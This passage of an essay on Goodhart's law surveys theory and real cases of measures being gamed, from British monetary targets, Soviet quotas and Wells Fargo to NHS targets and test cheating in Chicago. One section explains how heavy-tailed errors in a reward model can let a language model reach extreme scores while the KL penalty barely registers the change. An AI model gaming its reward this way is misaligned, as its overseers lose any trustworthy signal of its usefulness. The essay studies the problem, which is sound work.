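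These conditions also need less information about the goal than compactness does. Minimal Balance requires knowing only which states are best. Actual Balance requires knowing which states are better than others, but not by how much. Neth also distinguishes two kinds of loss. The *ideal proxy loss* compares the outcome with the best affordable state and is about 2.4 in the example. The *actual proxy loss* compares the outcome with the starting state and is 1.75 from (3, 3) but −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2). The ideal loss matters when an institution considers paying for a better measure. In the example, measuring beauty as well is worthwhile if it costs less than about 2.4.

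Actual Balance is plausible for schools, because few parents would accept higher scores as compensation if pupils lost every skill the tests omit. But whether the condition holds depends on the goal and the starting point, so it needs checking in each case. A school system in which children learn almost nothing may resemble the second row of the table, and crude pursuit of test scores could improve it.

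The argument also assumes that the optimiser controls every feature. An education authority, for example, cannot reduce children's curiosity to its minimum, because parents, friends and libraries also encourage it. Neth acknowledges that this lack of control might prevent harm, but thinks it unwise to rely on it.

### Rare, large errors

The goal can also fall for reasons other than scarcity. In the earlier example of an authority that selects schools without changing them, learning and luck followed bell curves of equal spread, and expected learning rose by half a point for each point of score, however high the score. That result depends on how the errors are distributed. Under a bell curve, very large errors are so rare that an exceptional score nearly always requires a good school as well as good luck.

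Other errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Most errors may be tiny, but occasionally one is enormous, as when a school gets hold of the exam paper beforehand. An extreme score then probably comes from one enormous error, so we can learn hardly anything about the school from it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calculates what happens to the goal as the regulator raises the score it demands. In one case, learning is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. If, for example, the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x^2.5, a school with learning of 1 needs an error of at least 1 to reach a score of 2, while a school with no learning needs at least 2. The better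 school is therefore 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as likely to qualify. To reach a score of 11, the schools need errors of at least 10 and 11, so the better school is only about 1.3 times as likely to qualify.

If errors are usually small, average learning among the selected schools is close to 1 when the cut-off is near 1. It drops to 0.88 at a cut-off of 1.1, to 0.64 at 2 and to 0.52 at 11. As the cut-off rises further, it approaches 0.5, the average of all schools, so the authority does about as well as if it had chosen schools at random.

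Among the schools that pass, a higher score can even indicate less learning. When errors follow a power law, the higher the threshold an error has to exceed, the further it tends to exceed it. With a cut-off of 2, passing schools with learning of 1 score 2.67 on average, while those with no learning score 3.33, because they needed larger errors to pass. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define the strong version of Goodhart's law by this negative correlation between the measure and the goal among top scorers. The table shows how the goal itself behaves in several of their cases.

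| Goal | Error | Goal as the cut-off rises |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve, independent of the goal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential tail, independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law | Thinner power law, independent | Keeps rising |
| No lower limit | Heaviest tail where the goal is worst | Can fall without limit |

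El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computer calculations suggested that the goal rises, falls and then rises again when the error follows a log-normal distribution, which is also heavy-tailed. This would resemble the pattern of Sohl-Dickstein's three curves, but the two researchers could not prove it and warn that the calculations may be unreliable.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results with AI training in mind. If errors are independent of the goal and have much heavier tails than it does, selecting for ever higher scores brings the goal's expected value back to its average before selection. "Catastrophic" here means no better than not optimising at all. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, its expected value grows without limit.

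As a safeguard, developers of language models often penalise a model during training for moving away from its original behaviour, with the distance measured by KL divergence. A heavy-tailed error in the reward can make this penalty ineffective. To raise its average reward by 10, a model could produce an answer with a reward of 1,000 once in every 100 attempts, or one with a reward of 1,000,000 once in every 100,000. Under a heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the extreme answers become rarer and their rewards larger. The model then looks almost unchanged and scores extremely well, but its answers are on average no more useful than before.

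### When errors depend on the goal

The reassuring results for light tails apply only when the error is independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose that learning follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test is exact for schools below −1 or above 1, but for the middling schools in between it adds a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2. The test is unbiased at every level of learning and has no heavy tails. Yet a school that scores 10 is almost certainly a middling one with a large error, since practically no schools have learning of 10. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected learning of schools above a cut-off score tends to 0 as the cut-off rises. Under these assumptions it should tend to 1, the top of the middling range, because schools there need slightly less error to reach the cut-off. In either case, raising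 the cut-off eventually stops increasing expected learning.

Dependence can do much more harm than this. The last row of the table shows a case where El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave worse candidates heavier-tailed errors. At every level of the goal, the errors average zero and have the same variance, so an ordinary check of the measure's accuracy would not reveal the problem. But the highest scores increasingly come from the worst candidates, and the expected goal falls without limit. Something similar could happen if the weakest schools were the most likely to obtain the exam paper in advance.

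Lighter tails can sometimes lead to a worse result than heavier ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a case in which the goal cannot fall below zero and large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. As the cut-off m rises, the expected goal shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m^(b − 1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. A tenfold higher cut-off reduces it about a hundredfold if b is 3 and a thousandfold if b is 4. The reduction is greater with a lighter tail because a given error is then stronger evidence of a low goal.

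Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case "strong" only if the goal tends to its lowest possible value, a stricter definition than El-Mhamdi used with Hoang. They add a "benign" version, in which the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the top scorers but the goal keeps rising. This happens with bell curves. Among candidates with nearly identical, very high scores, the remaining differences in score barely predict the goal, even though the group as a whole is excellent. A weak correlation among the winners of a competition is therefore poor evidence that the competition has failed.

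These theorems are hard to apply because a regulator rarely knows how the errors in its measure are distributed. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, so they could not rule out rare, extreme errors. They also suspect that the errors depend on the goal, which would explain why other researchers have measured declining quality under heavy optimisation.

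### Speed, strategy and the turning point

Most of these results describe a limit, in which the optimiser has maximised the proxy or the cut-off has risen indefinitely. An authority with a thousand schools cannot select the best one in a million, and a website may change its ranking rules long before diversity reaches zero. The results do not establish how quickly the harm arrives, which Neth points out would require further assumptions about the path the optimiser takes. Friction can keep a proxy useful for decades even if maximising it would be disastrous.

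The selection theorems also take the relationship between learning and error as given, whereas people change it once something depends on the score. Suppose that learning and error are at first independent and each have a variance of 1, so the slope is again one half. The authority then attaches money to the scores, and the schools where pupils learn least take up drilling most eagerly. Let the variance of the error grow to 4, and let the covariance between learning and error become −1.5. The slope, which is the covariance of learning and score divided by the variance of the score, is now

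(1 − 1.5) / (1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25

Each extra point of score now goes with a quarter of a point less learning, on average. Every distribution is still a bell curve, so checking for heavy tails would not have revealed the danger. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign result does not cover this case, because it requires the goal to vary more than the error.

The turning point is also difficult to locate. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough rule that a regulator should not select a smaller fraction of candidates than

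√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal among all candidates. With a correlation of 0.99, this comes to about 14 per cent. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The exact point depends on the shape of the error, and with bell curves a regulator can be far more selective.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for turning points by training programs in small simulated worlds, including grids and branching trees. They used random goals and proxies that differed from those goals by varying amounts. As they increased the optimisation pressure on the proxy, performance on the goal first rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That percentage depends on the worlds they chose and can't be used as an estimate for schools or governments, but it shows that a decline is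 far from inevitable when the proxy differs from the goal.

They explain the decline with geometry. Every possible strategy corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and the proxy and the goal each correspond to a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction, which also improves the goal as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the point reaches a side of the solid, it can only move along that side, and a move that still raises the proxy may lower the goal. Neth's example has the same structure, since extra happiness does no harm until resources run out.

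Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the decline begins. The rule requires an upper bound on the angle between proxy and goal. If the bound is too low, training can continue into the decline, and if it is set cautiously high, training may stop while the goal is still improving. Observing the goal directly would avoid this problem, but regulators seldom can. Even a regulator that notices a decline may not know the cause. Neth notes that the effects of pursuing a proxy can take time to appear, and that an unrelated event such as a natural disaster can make things worse while pursuing the proxy is still doing good.

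## Economic cases: money supply, production quotas and sales targets

Britain's attempts to control its money supply gave Goodhart's law its name. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, governments of both parties tried to reduce inflation partly by limiting a proxy for it, the growth of broad money, which consists of notes, coins and bank deposits. Statisticians called the total M3 and used £M3 for a version restricted to sterling.

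The reasoning starts from an identity. National income in cash terms equals the stock of money multiplied by its velocity, the rate at which money circulates. In growth rates, this is roughly

growth of money + growth of velocity = growth of cash incomes

If velocity is predictable, a government that limits the money supply also limits the growth of cash incomes, and so eventually of prices. In *The 1981 Budget*, Needham describes how Bank of England economists, including Goodhart, concluded around 1970 that velocity was fairly stable. The government scrapped its ceilings on bank lending in 1971 and planned to control money through interest rates instead. In March 1972 officials set an unpublished target of 20 per cent growth in M3 for the year.

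M3 grew by 27 per cent, and by December 1973, when the government in effect gave up the policy, it had grown by 72 per cent in all. The highest inflation in British history followed. Goodhart had this failure in mind in 1975. Yet the government had hardly pursued the proxy. The prime minister, Edward Heath, cared more about his target for economic growth and resisted the higher interest rates that would have slowed lending. The old relationship broke down after banks gained new freedom to compete, which fits the Lucas critique at least as well as Strathern's slogan.

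### The corset on bank deposits

In December 1973 the authorities tried a more direct method, which bankers nicknamed the corset. The Bank of England's 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*, explains that a bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate had to place money with the Bank of England, where it earned no interest. Suppose the rules allowed a bank £1,000 million of interest-bearing deposits and it took £1,060 million. Under the scale in force from late 1974, it had to place with the Bank 5 per cent of the first £30 million of the excess, 25 per cent of the next £20 million and half of the last £10 million, a total of £11.5 million.

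Lending then moved elsewhere. A company that wanted to borrow could issue a bill, a promise to pay on a fixed date, and ask its bank to guarantee it. An investor who bought the bill held something about as safe and as easy to sell as a large bank deposit. The company got its money, but the transaction didn't appear in the bank's deposits or in £M3. The stock of such bills outside the banking system rose from £150 million in early 1978 to nearly £2,700 million during the last of the corset's three periods, from June 1978 to June 1980. A parliamentary answer in Hansard (1986) implies that £M3 was about £56 billion in May 1979, so the bills came to nearly 5 per cent of that, while the government's target ranges for £M3 were only 4 percentage points wide.

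After the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, British residents could also borrow and deposit sterling abroad. The Governor of the Bank of England asked British banks not to evade the corset in this way, but he had no such influence over foreign banks. Some banks also appear to have built up their deposits while the corset was off, so that they would start from a higher base when it returned. Officials responded by backdating the base.

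When the corset ended, much of the business returned to the banks. In the month to mid-July 1980, the bills held outside the banking system fell by £1,000 million and private deposits rose by £3,000 million. Officials could not tell how much of the jump in £M3 was new lending and how much was old lending returning to the statistics.

The Bank of England concluded that the corset had largely contained the deposits it penalised but had diverted business into other channels. It doubted that penalising a wider range of business would have helped, since counting the bills might have encouraged forms of lending that were harder to observe. Each round of the corset also came with other measures, such as higher interest rates or spending cuts, so nobody can say how much credit there would have been without it. The weak version of Goodhart's law fits best, because holding down the measured deposits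 did less and less to restrain credit, but there is no evidence that doing so increased credit.

### Targets for sterling M3

Published monetary targets began in July 1976, under a Labour government. In *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, Hotson (2010), a former junior economist at the Bank of England, stresses that officials had no reliable equation for broad money when they adopted the targets. They wanted to reassure financial markets and restrain public spending, and one Bank director hoped for "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck". The targets could restrain spending because government borrowing from banks added to £M3, the measure of broad money used as a proxy for inflation.

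Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government made the targets more ambitious. In March 1980 it announced target ranges for the next four years, falling from 7–11 per cent to 4–8 per cent. The table shows the years for which Needham, Hotson and parliamentary records give figures.

| Financial year | Target for growth, per cent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1976/77 | 9–13 | 8 |
| 1977/78 | 9–13 | 16 |
| 1978/79 | 8–12 | 11 |
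| 1979/80 | 7–11 | Annual rate of 12.1 by February 1980 |
| 1980/81 | 7–11 | About 8 points too high |
| 1985/86 | Suspended in October 1985 | Above range |
| 1986/87 | 11–15 | Annual rate of 18 in October 1986 |

Monetary Frameworks, a classification of countries' monetary regimes, counts six misses in the eleven years from 1976/77. Yet annual retail price inflation fell from 21.9 per cent in May 1980 to 12.6 per cent in March 1981, even though £M3 had just overshot its target by its widest margin. Inflation was below 10 per cent by April 1982 and around 3 per cent in October 1986. Between May 1979 and March 1986, £M3 rose by 123 per cent.

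In 1980 the proxy, £M3, was misleading. Its growth suggested that policy was too loose, but interest rates had reached a record 17 per cent, the pound was rising and the economy was entering a recession in which output fell by 5.9 per cent. Hotson reports that the Governor, Gordon Richardson, compared £M3 to a garden thermometer that must be broken if it shows warmth when there is frost on the ground. Ministers cut interest rates that July and again in November, although £M3 was still above its range. In January 1981 a Swiss economist, Jürg Niehans, told officials that a much narrower measure of money had been shrinking in real terms since mid-1979.

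Needham blames the depth of the recession mainly on misguided monetary policy. But Richardson's successor told Hotson in 1986 that the economy, and the trade unions in particular, had needed a shock.

The Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money*, the Governor's next lecture that year, explains why £M3 had become so hard to interpret. The velocity of broad money had risen fairly steadily from the end of the war until 1979, except in 1971–73, but from 1980 it fell by about 4 per cent a year. If a government wants cash incomes to grow by 8 per cent while velocity falls by 4 per cent, money has to grow by about 12 per cent, which would have breached a 7–11 per cent range. The Governor attributed the change to the end of lending controls, competition for deposits and higher real interest rates. Banks had entered the mortgage market, and household debt rose from about 40 per cent of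 annual income to almost 70 per cent. Households and companies were borrowing more and also holding more in the bank, without necessarily spending more.

The government had meanwhile been lowering £M3 directly by selling more bonds than it needed to finance its deficit. Investors paid for the bonds out of bank deposits, which reduced £M3. The Chancellor, Nigel Lawson, ended this practice in 1985 and suspended the target that October. According to a government answer in Hansard, he did so because returning £M3 to its range would have required a tightening of policy that other indicators did not justify. The 1987 Budget set no target for broad money (Hansard, 1987). Britain then tried targeting the exchange rate. It later targeted inflation itself, as the Bank of England's *Evolution of the monetary framework* (1997) describes.

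Neither the weak nor the strong version describes the £M3 years well, because the government mostly missed its target for the proxy but still made progress towards the goal of lower inflation. Higher interest rates and the recession contributed to the fall in inflation, but inflation also fell in other large economies. Strict pursuit of £M3 would probably have deepened the recession, but ministers overrode their own target. The experience fits Goodhart's original sentence better, since a statistical relationship stopped being usable, although much of the change in velocity came from deregulation and competition rather than from the pursuit of £M3. In the terms of John and colleagues, the breakdown was largely an open failure, whereas avoidance of the corset was a closed one.

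### Soviet output quotas

Soviet planners put much more pressure on their measures than British ministers did. They wanted useful goods but could not inspect every product, so they gave factories quotas in tonnes, metres or roubles and made managers' bonuses depend on meeting them. According to Alec Nove, a British economist who specialised in the Soviet economy, factories made sheet glass too thick and heavy when the plan counted it in tonnes, and too thin when the plan counted it in square metres. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained in 1959 that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could because the plan measured output by weight.

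*Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), by the American economist Joseph Berliner, drew on interviews with emigrants who had worked in Soviet industry. It described managers who hid part of their capacity from the planners, hoarded materials, let quality slip and rushed to meet the quota at the end of the month. A manager who fell slightly short could lose the whole bonus, so it made sense to keep some capacity and materials in reserve.

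The best-known example is a nail factory that makes one gigantic nail to meet a quota set by weight. The example is fictional and comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. Readers presumably found it funny because they recognised the problem.

Success brought a penalty of its own, because planners used this year's output to set next year's quota. Martin Weitzman, an American economist, modelled this "ratchet" in 1980. In a simple form of the model, a factory earns a bonus of b for each unit it produces above its quota, and the planner then moves the quota by a fraction λ of the gap between output and quota. One extra unit this year raises next year's quota by λ, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on. If the manager discounts future bonuses at an interest rate r, the lasting reward for that unit is

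b × r / (r + λ)

If the interest rate is 10 per cent and the planner adds 30 per cent of any excess output to the quota, the manager effectively receives only a quarter of the stated bonus. The manager may then do better by producing less than the factory could. A planner who promised not to change the quota would restore the full incentive, but would have to ignore useful information about what the factory can do.

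These accounts are good evidence that quotas distorted production, but they do not measure how much was lost, and Soviet heavy industry grew quickly for decades under the same system. The strong version can apply to particular goods, since glass too thin to use is worse than a smaller amount of good glass. The weak version is a safer claim about industry as a whole, because rising tonnage overstated the gain in useful output, but there may still have been a gain.

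### China's grain reports

In 1958 Mao Zedong's government launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly. The state needed grain to feed the cities and pay for imports, and it judged local officials by the harvests they reported. Officials competed to announce record yields, and those who doubted the figures risked being treated as enemies of the campaign. The government first claimed a 1958 harvest of 375 million tonnes, but later official statistics put it at about 200 million.

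The reports mattered because the state relied partly on them to decide how much grain to take from the countryside. In 1959 the harvest fell, but procurement rose. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to 45 million.

In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared estimate that food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed for subsistence. They also find that regions with more food per person had higher death rates that year, the reverse of the usual pattern. They argue that this happened because the state fixed procurement in advance and could not respond when harvests fell short.

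An invented example shows how this could happen. Two regions each need 100 units of grain, and the state sets each region's quota at its expected harvest minus 110 units. The richer region expects 300 units, so it owes 190, and the poorer one expects 150, so it owes 40. Both harvests then turn out 20 per cent smaller than expected. The richer region harvests 240 and keeps 50, while the poorer one harvests 120 and keeps 80. The more productive region is therefore 50 units short of what it needs and the other only 20, even though nobody has lied. If officials in the richer region had also exaggerated their expected harvest by 20 units, it would have kept only 30.

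Historians and economists give other causes for the famine too. The campaign moved farm workers to steel furnaces and construction sites, and collective farming weakened the incentive to work. Communal kitchens wasted food in the first months, the weather was poor in some regions, and the state kept exporting grain. In the summer of 1959 Mao denounced officials who had criticised the campaign, which discouraged others from reporting hunger. The inflated reports contributed to the famine, but no one can say precisely what share of the deaths they caused.

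This case fits the strong version of proxy failure, because officials raised the reported harvest while people's access to food collapsed. Many of the reports were also fraudulent, and officials had strong reasons not to weigh the grain.

### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, wanted customers to rely on it for most of their financial needs. It measured this by "cross-selling", the number of its products each household held, and gave branch staff quotas for selling more. Investors also followed the figure.

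Wells Fargo staff who could not sell enough accounts to meet their targets opened them without asking customers. In a September 2016 order based partly on the bank's own analysis, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, reported that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and submitted about 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised. Some employees moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look active. The bank had dismissed roughly 5,300 employees for improper sales practices since 2011, and it agreed to pay 185 million dollars in penalties to the bureau, another federal regulator and the city and county of Los Angeles. A wider review in 2017 raised the number of potentially unauthorised accounts to as many as 3.5 million. These counts include accounts that looked suspicious in the data, so some may have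 been genuine.

In 2020 Wells Fargo paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations by the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the agreed statement of facts, which covers 2002 to 2016, people inside the bank called such practices "gaming". The mass dismissals had not stopped the gaming, because the quotas remained and new employees faced the same choice.

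The strong version fits the bank's stated goal of stronger customer relationships. An account that a customer never wanted weakens her relationship with the bank, even though the measure records a stronger one. It is harder to say whether the quotas as a whole lost the bank money, since staff also sold products that customers did want.

### Earnings targets

Senior managers face similar pressure from investors, who compare each quarter's earnings with the same quarter a year earlier and with analysts' forecasts. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80 per cent said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project even if this cost the company some value. Far fewer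 were willing to change accounting assumptions.

These managers described diverted effort rather than fraud. The savings would be real and the reported profit correct, but the company would lose more in long-term value than it gained in current earnings. By the managers' own account, then, the strong version of Goodhart's law applies at the margin. The survey covers only what executives said they would do, so it cannot show how much value companies lose. Earnings targets may also keep managers from wasting money, which the survey was not designed to measure.

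### Profit as a proxy

A company's profit is itself a proxy if the goal is value to society. Oliver Braganza, one of John's co-authors, simulated competition on such a proxy in *Proxyeconomics* (2022). The competing agents differ in how far their practices serve the proxy rather than the shared goal. Losing agents risk dropping out and being replaced by slightly varied copies of more successful ones. Agents also care about the goal to some extent and can adjust their effort.

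If selection is the only force in the model, practices drift towards serving only the proxy. When agents also care about the goal, the drift stops earlier, but competition can still keep them in practices they would prefer to abandon. A firm that gives up profit for reasons of conscience may be replaced by one that doesn't. This can happen under the model's assumptions, but the model does not estimate how far profit and social value diverge in any real industry.

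Many economists have more confidence in selection. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition favours firms that make profits, whether or not their managers understand why. This supports John and colleagues' point that competition pushes firms to correct the measures they use internally, though correction can be slow. The practices at Wells Fargo lasted more than a decade, and journalists, a city attorney and regulators, not competitors, exposed them.

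Competition that eliminates unprofitable firms makes the survivors better at earning profits, but profit may or may not be a good proxy for social value. The effect on everyone else depends on how firms earn their profits. A bakery with several competitors in town does well by selling good bread. If customers cannot judge what they are buying, or if somebody else bears the costs, the same competition can reward firms for making things worse.

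## Political cases: war reporting, public services and elections

Armies, health services and governments lack the market pressure that can make firms correct a misleading measure, and their goals are usually harder to measure than profit. Their leaders rely on reported figures, which often come from the people those figures are used to judge.

### Body counts in Vietnam

The Vietnam War had no front line whose movement could show who was winning. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces there from 1964 to 1968, hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. Officers therefore reported the number of enemy dead after each action. Their superiors added up these counts as evidence of progress and also used them to judge the officers.

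Units could raise the body count by guessing, by counting the same body twice or by listing dead civilians as fighters. For *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed more than a hundred American generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61 per cent said that units often inflated the count. During Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968–69, one division reported 10,899 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons. The army's inspector general later estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the dead were civilians. Washington wanted the rural population to support the South Vietnamese government, and these killings undermined that support while raising the body count.

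Even an accurate body count would have misled the generals. Pentagon analysts pointed out that the enemy started most of the fighting and could limit its losses by avoiding battle. About 200,000 young men also reached military age in North Vietnam each year. In John and colleagues' terms, the body count was an open failure because it did not track progress toward the goal even when nobody inflated it. The pressure to report high numbers added a closed failure.

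### Hospital targets in England

Targets for the National Health Service (NHS) in England had more mixed results. In 2000 Tony Blair's government announced that it would cut the longest permitted wait for a planned hospital admission from 18 months to 6 by the end of 2005. From 2001 it published star ratings for NHS trusts, the local bodies that run hospitals and ambulance services, based on about 50 measures. Managers of badly rated trusts could lose their jobs, and managers of well-rated ones gained more freedom. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) called the system "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning. They described both large reported improvements and evidence of gaming.

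| Target | Reported change | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Some trusts managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000; the worst managed nearly 70 per cent in 2002–03 | A third of trusts had "corrected" response times |
| Patients to leave accident and emergency (A&E) departments within 4 hours | Share staying longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time |
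| No waits for planned admission above the annual limit | Almost nobody waited more than 12 months by March 2003 | Nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records |

The number of ambulance responses normally declines fairly smoothly with each extra minute of response time. In the suspect trusts it jumped at eight minutes and dropped just afterwards, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as punctual. Trusts also differed in what they called life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50 per cent.

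Patients' own accounts cast doubt on the A&E figures. In 2004–05 official statistics showed that 96 per cent of patients spent less than four hours in A&E, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had. The survey figure had been 69 per cent two years earlier, so patients did report an improvement, though a smaller one than the official statistics implied.

In the worst case Bevan and Hood describe, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and probably more. This is an example of Holmström and Milgrom's problem of measured and unmeasured tasks. Nobody systematically audited the data behind the star ratings, and Bevan and Hood concluded that no one knew how much of the reported improvement was real.

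### Comparing England with Scotland

Scotland made it possible to estimate the real improvement. Its government took control of health policy in 1999 and did not adopt the English system of tightening targets and sanctions. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared how waits changed in the two countries. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the Scottish change from the English one, so that anything affecting both countries equally cancels out. For the average wait, leaving aside a small common trend, their figures come to

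(−0.7 days in England) − (+12.0 days in Scotland) = −12.7 days

At the 90th percentile, a wait that only a tenth of patients exceeded, the difference was 55 days.

Most of the estimated benefit is therefore an increase in waiting that England avoided, so the result depends on whether English waits would otherwise have risen as Scottish ones did. Propper and colleagues found that the effect remained after allowing for spending, staffing and the population's health, and that waits in Wales and Northern Ireland had developed much as they had in Scotland. *Naming & Shaming*, which Bevan later wrote with Besley and Burchardi (2009), compared England with Wales and, according to Propper and colleagues, also found that targets reduced waiting.

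The Scottish figures also had problems. An earlier study, *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007), showed that Scotland left certain patients out of its published waiting lists, including those who had turned down an admission date and those whose treatment doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 that excluded about 30,000 of the 109,000 people waiting. Scotland's weak targets had not made its statistics more honest, since the published figures showed hardly anyone waiting more than a year, but counted under English rules Scotland would have missed its own 12-month guarantee. Long waits fell in England relative to Scotland in all the data the study used. In the more cautious estimates, the share of patients waiting over six months fell by about 20 per cent and the share waiting over twelve months by about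 60 per cent.

The findings of gaming and of real improvement can both be right, partly because the two groups of researchers used different evidence. Bevan and Hood examined figures that trusts reported for their ratings. Propper and colleagues also used hospital discharge records, which neither government used to check performance against the targets. These records count the whole wait from the decision to admit a patient until the admission, including any weeks that a hospital excluded from the official waiting time by "suspending" the patient as temporarily unavailable. But they omit patients who left the list without treatment, about 15 per cent of those leaving English lists each quarter.

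The same hospital could both treat more patients and take others off its waiting list without treating them. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would breach the target unless treated within three months. For every extra percentage point, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients per quarter, removed about 14 more from its list and suspended about 8 more. Some of the removals may have been legitimate, since lists often include people who no longer need treatment, but the researchers could not trace what happened to the patients.

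They found no sign that care had suffered for the patients hospitals did treat. Emergency admissions did not fall, and deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 16 per cent. Death rates were no higher or lower at hospitals under more pressure from the targets, so the targets may not explain that fall. Mortality is also a crude measure of quality, since it would not change if twenty-five people lost their sight. *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, from the British health economics institute OHE, describes contrary evidence that hospitals cut waits in ways that worsened readmission rates.

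### What a spike at four hours means

The A&E target produced a cluster of patients leaving just before four hours, which Bevan and Hood listed among the signs of gaming. But a cluster just inside a target can come from faster service or from false records, and the two distributions can look alike. A patient treated after 3 hours 55 minutes who would otherwise have waited 4 hours 20 gains 25 minutes, while a patient whose ambulance arrives after 8 minutes 20 seconds gains nothing if somebody writes down 7 minutes 59.

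Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the cluster at four hours to estimate the target's effect on patients. They compared the actual distribution of times with the smoother one expected without a target. The target shortened stays by 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and doctors also gave more treatment and admitted more people. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, reports that the share of these patients who died within a year fell from 9 to 8.7 per cent, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The extra treatment cost about as much per year of healthy life gained as the NHS is normally willing to pay.

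Kelman and Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, an earlier study of all 155 English hospital trusts, likewise found large improvements in A&E waits between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted. Shorter stays in A&E may also improve survival. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a study of more than five million English patients, which found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission took six to eight hours. Patients who wait that long may differ from others in ways the data do not record, so this figure is weaker evidence than Gruber and colleagues' estimate.

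The target seems to have done more good than harm for A&E as a whole. That does not excuse the ambulance queues, which may have delayed help for people elsewhere.

### Test scores in Chicago

Chicago's public schools began attaching serious consequences to test scores in 1996. Pupils with low scores might have to repeat a year, and the district could put a school on probation if too few of its pupils read at the national norm. Teachers often had access to the answer sheets before anyone marked them.

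To find teachers who had changed their pupils' answers, *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) combined two signs. The first was an unusual jump in a class's scores followed by a poor result the next year, as would happen if the pupils had not learned the material. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of difficult questions after getting easier ones wrong. Either sign can have an innocent cause, since a good teacher can produce a jump in scores and a class that has practised one topic may give similar answers. But the two signs should seldom occur together in honest classrooms. If 5 per cent of classes show each sign and the signs are unrelated, only 0.25 per cent, or one in 400, will show both. A much larger share suggests cheating.

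Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that its frequency responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They told The Chicago Reporter that teachers seemed to react more to the risk of school probation than to the risk of summer school for pupils. Cheating usually turned up in only one classroom per school, so they suspected individual teachers rather than head teachers. In 2002 the district let them test their method by giving some classes a second exam under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected and hardly at all in classes whose teachers they had identified as unusually good.

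Cheating on this scale cannot explain a large rise across a city. Even if it added a school year to the scores of 5 per cent of classes, the average would rise by only a twentieth of a year. Changes in what honest teachers taught probably mattered more. In a 2005 article on the Chicago policy, Brian Jacob compared the city's test with a state exam that had no serious consequences for schools. Scores on the city's test rose sharply, but among younger pupils the policy did not raise scores on the state exam. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, made more pupils repeat a year before taking the tests, and spent less time on science and social studies.

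Younger pupils seem to have gained skills specific to the city's test, or to have tried harder on it. Nothing depended on the state exam, so they may also have put less effort into it, which could hide some real learning. At the least, the rise in the city's scores overstated what these pupils had learned.

### Gains under No Child Left Behind

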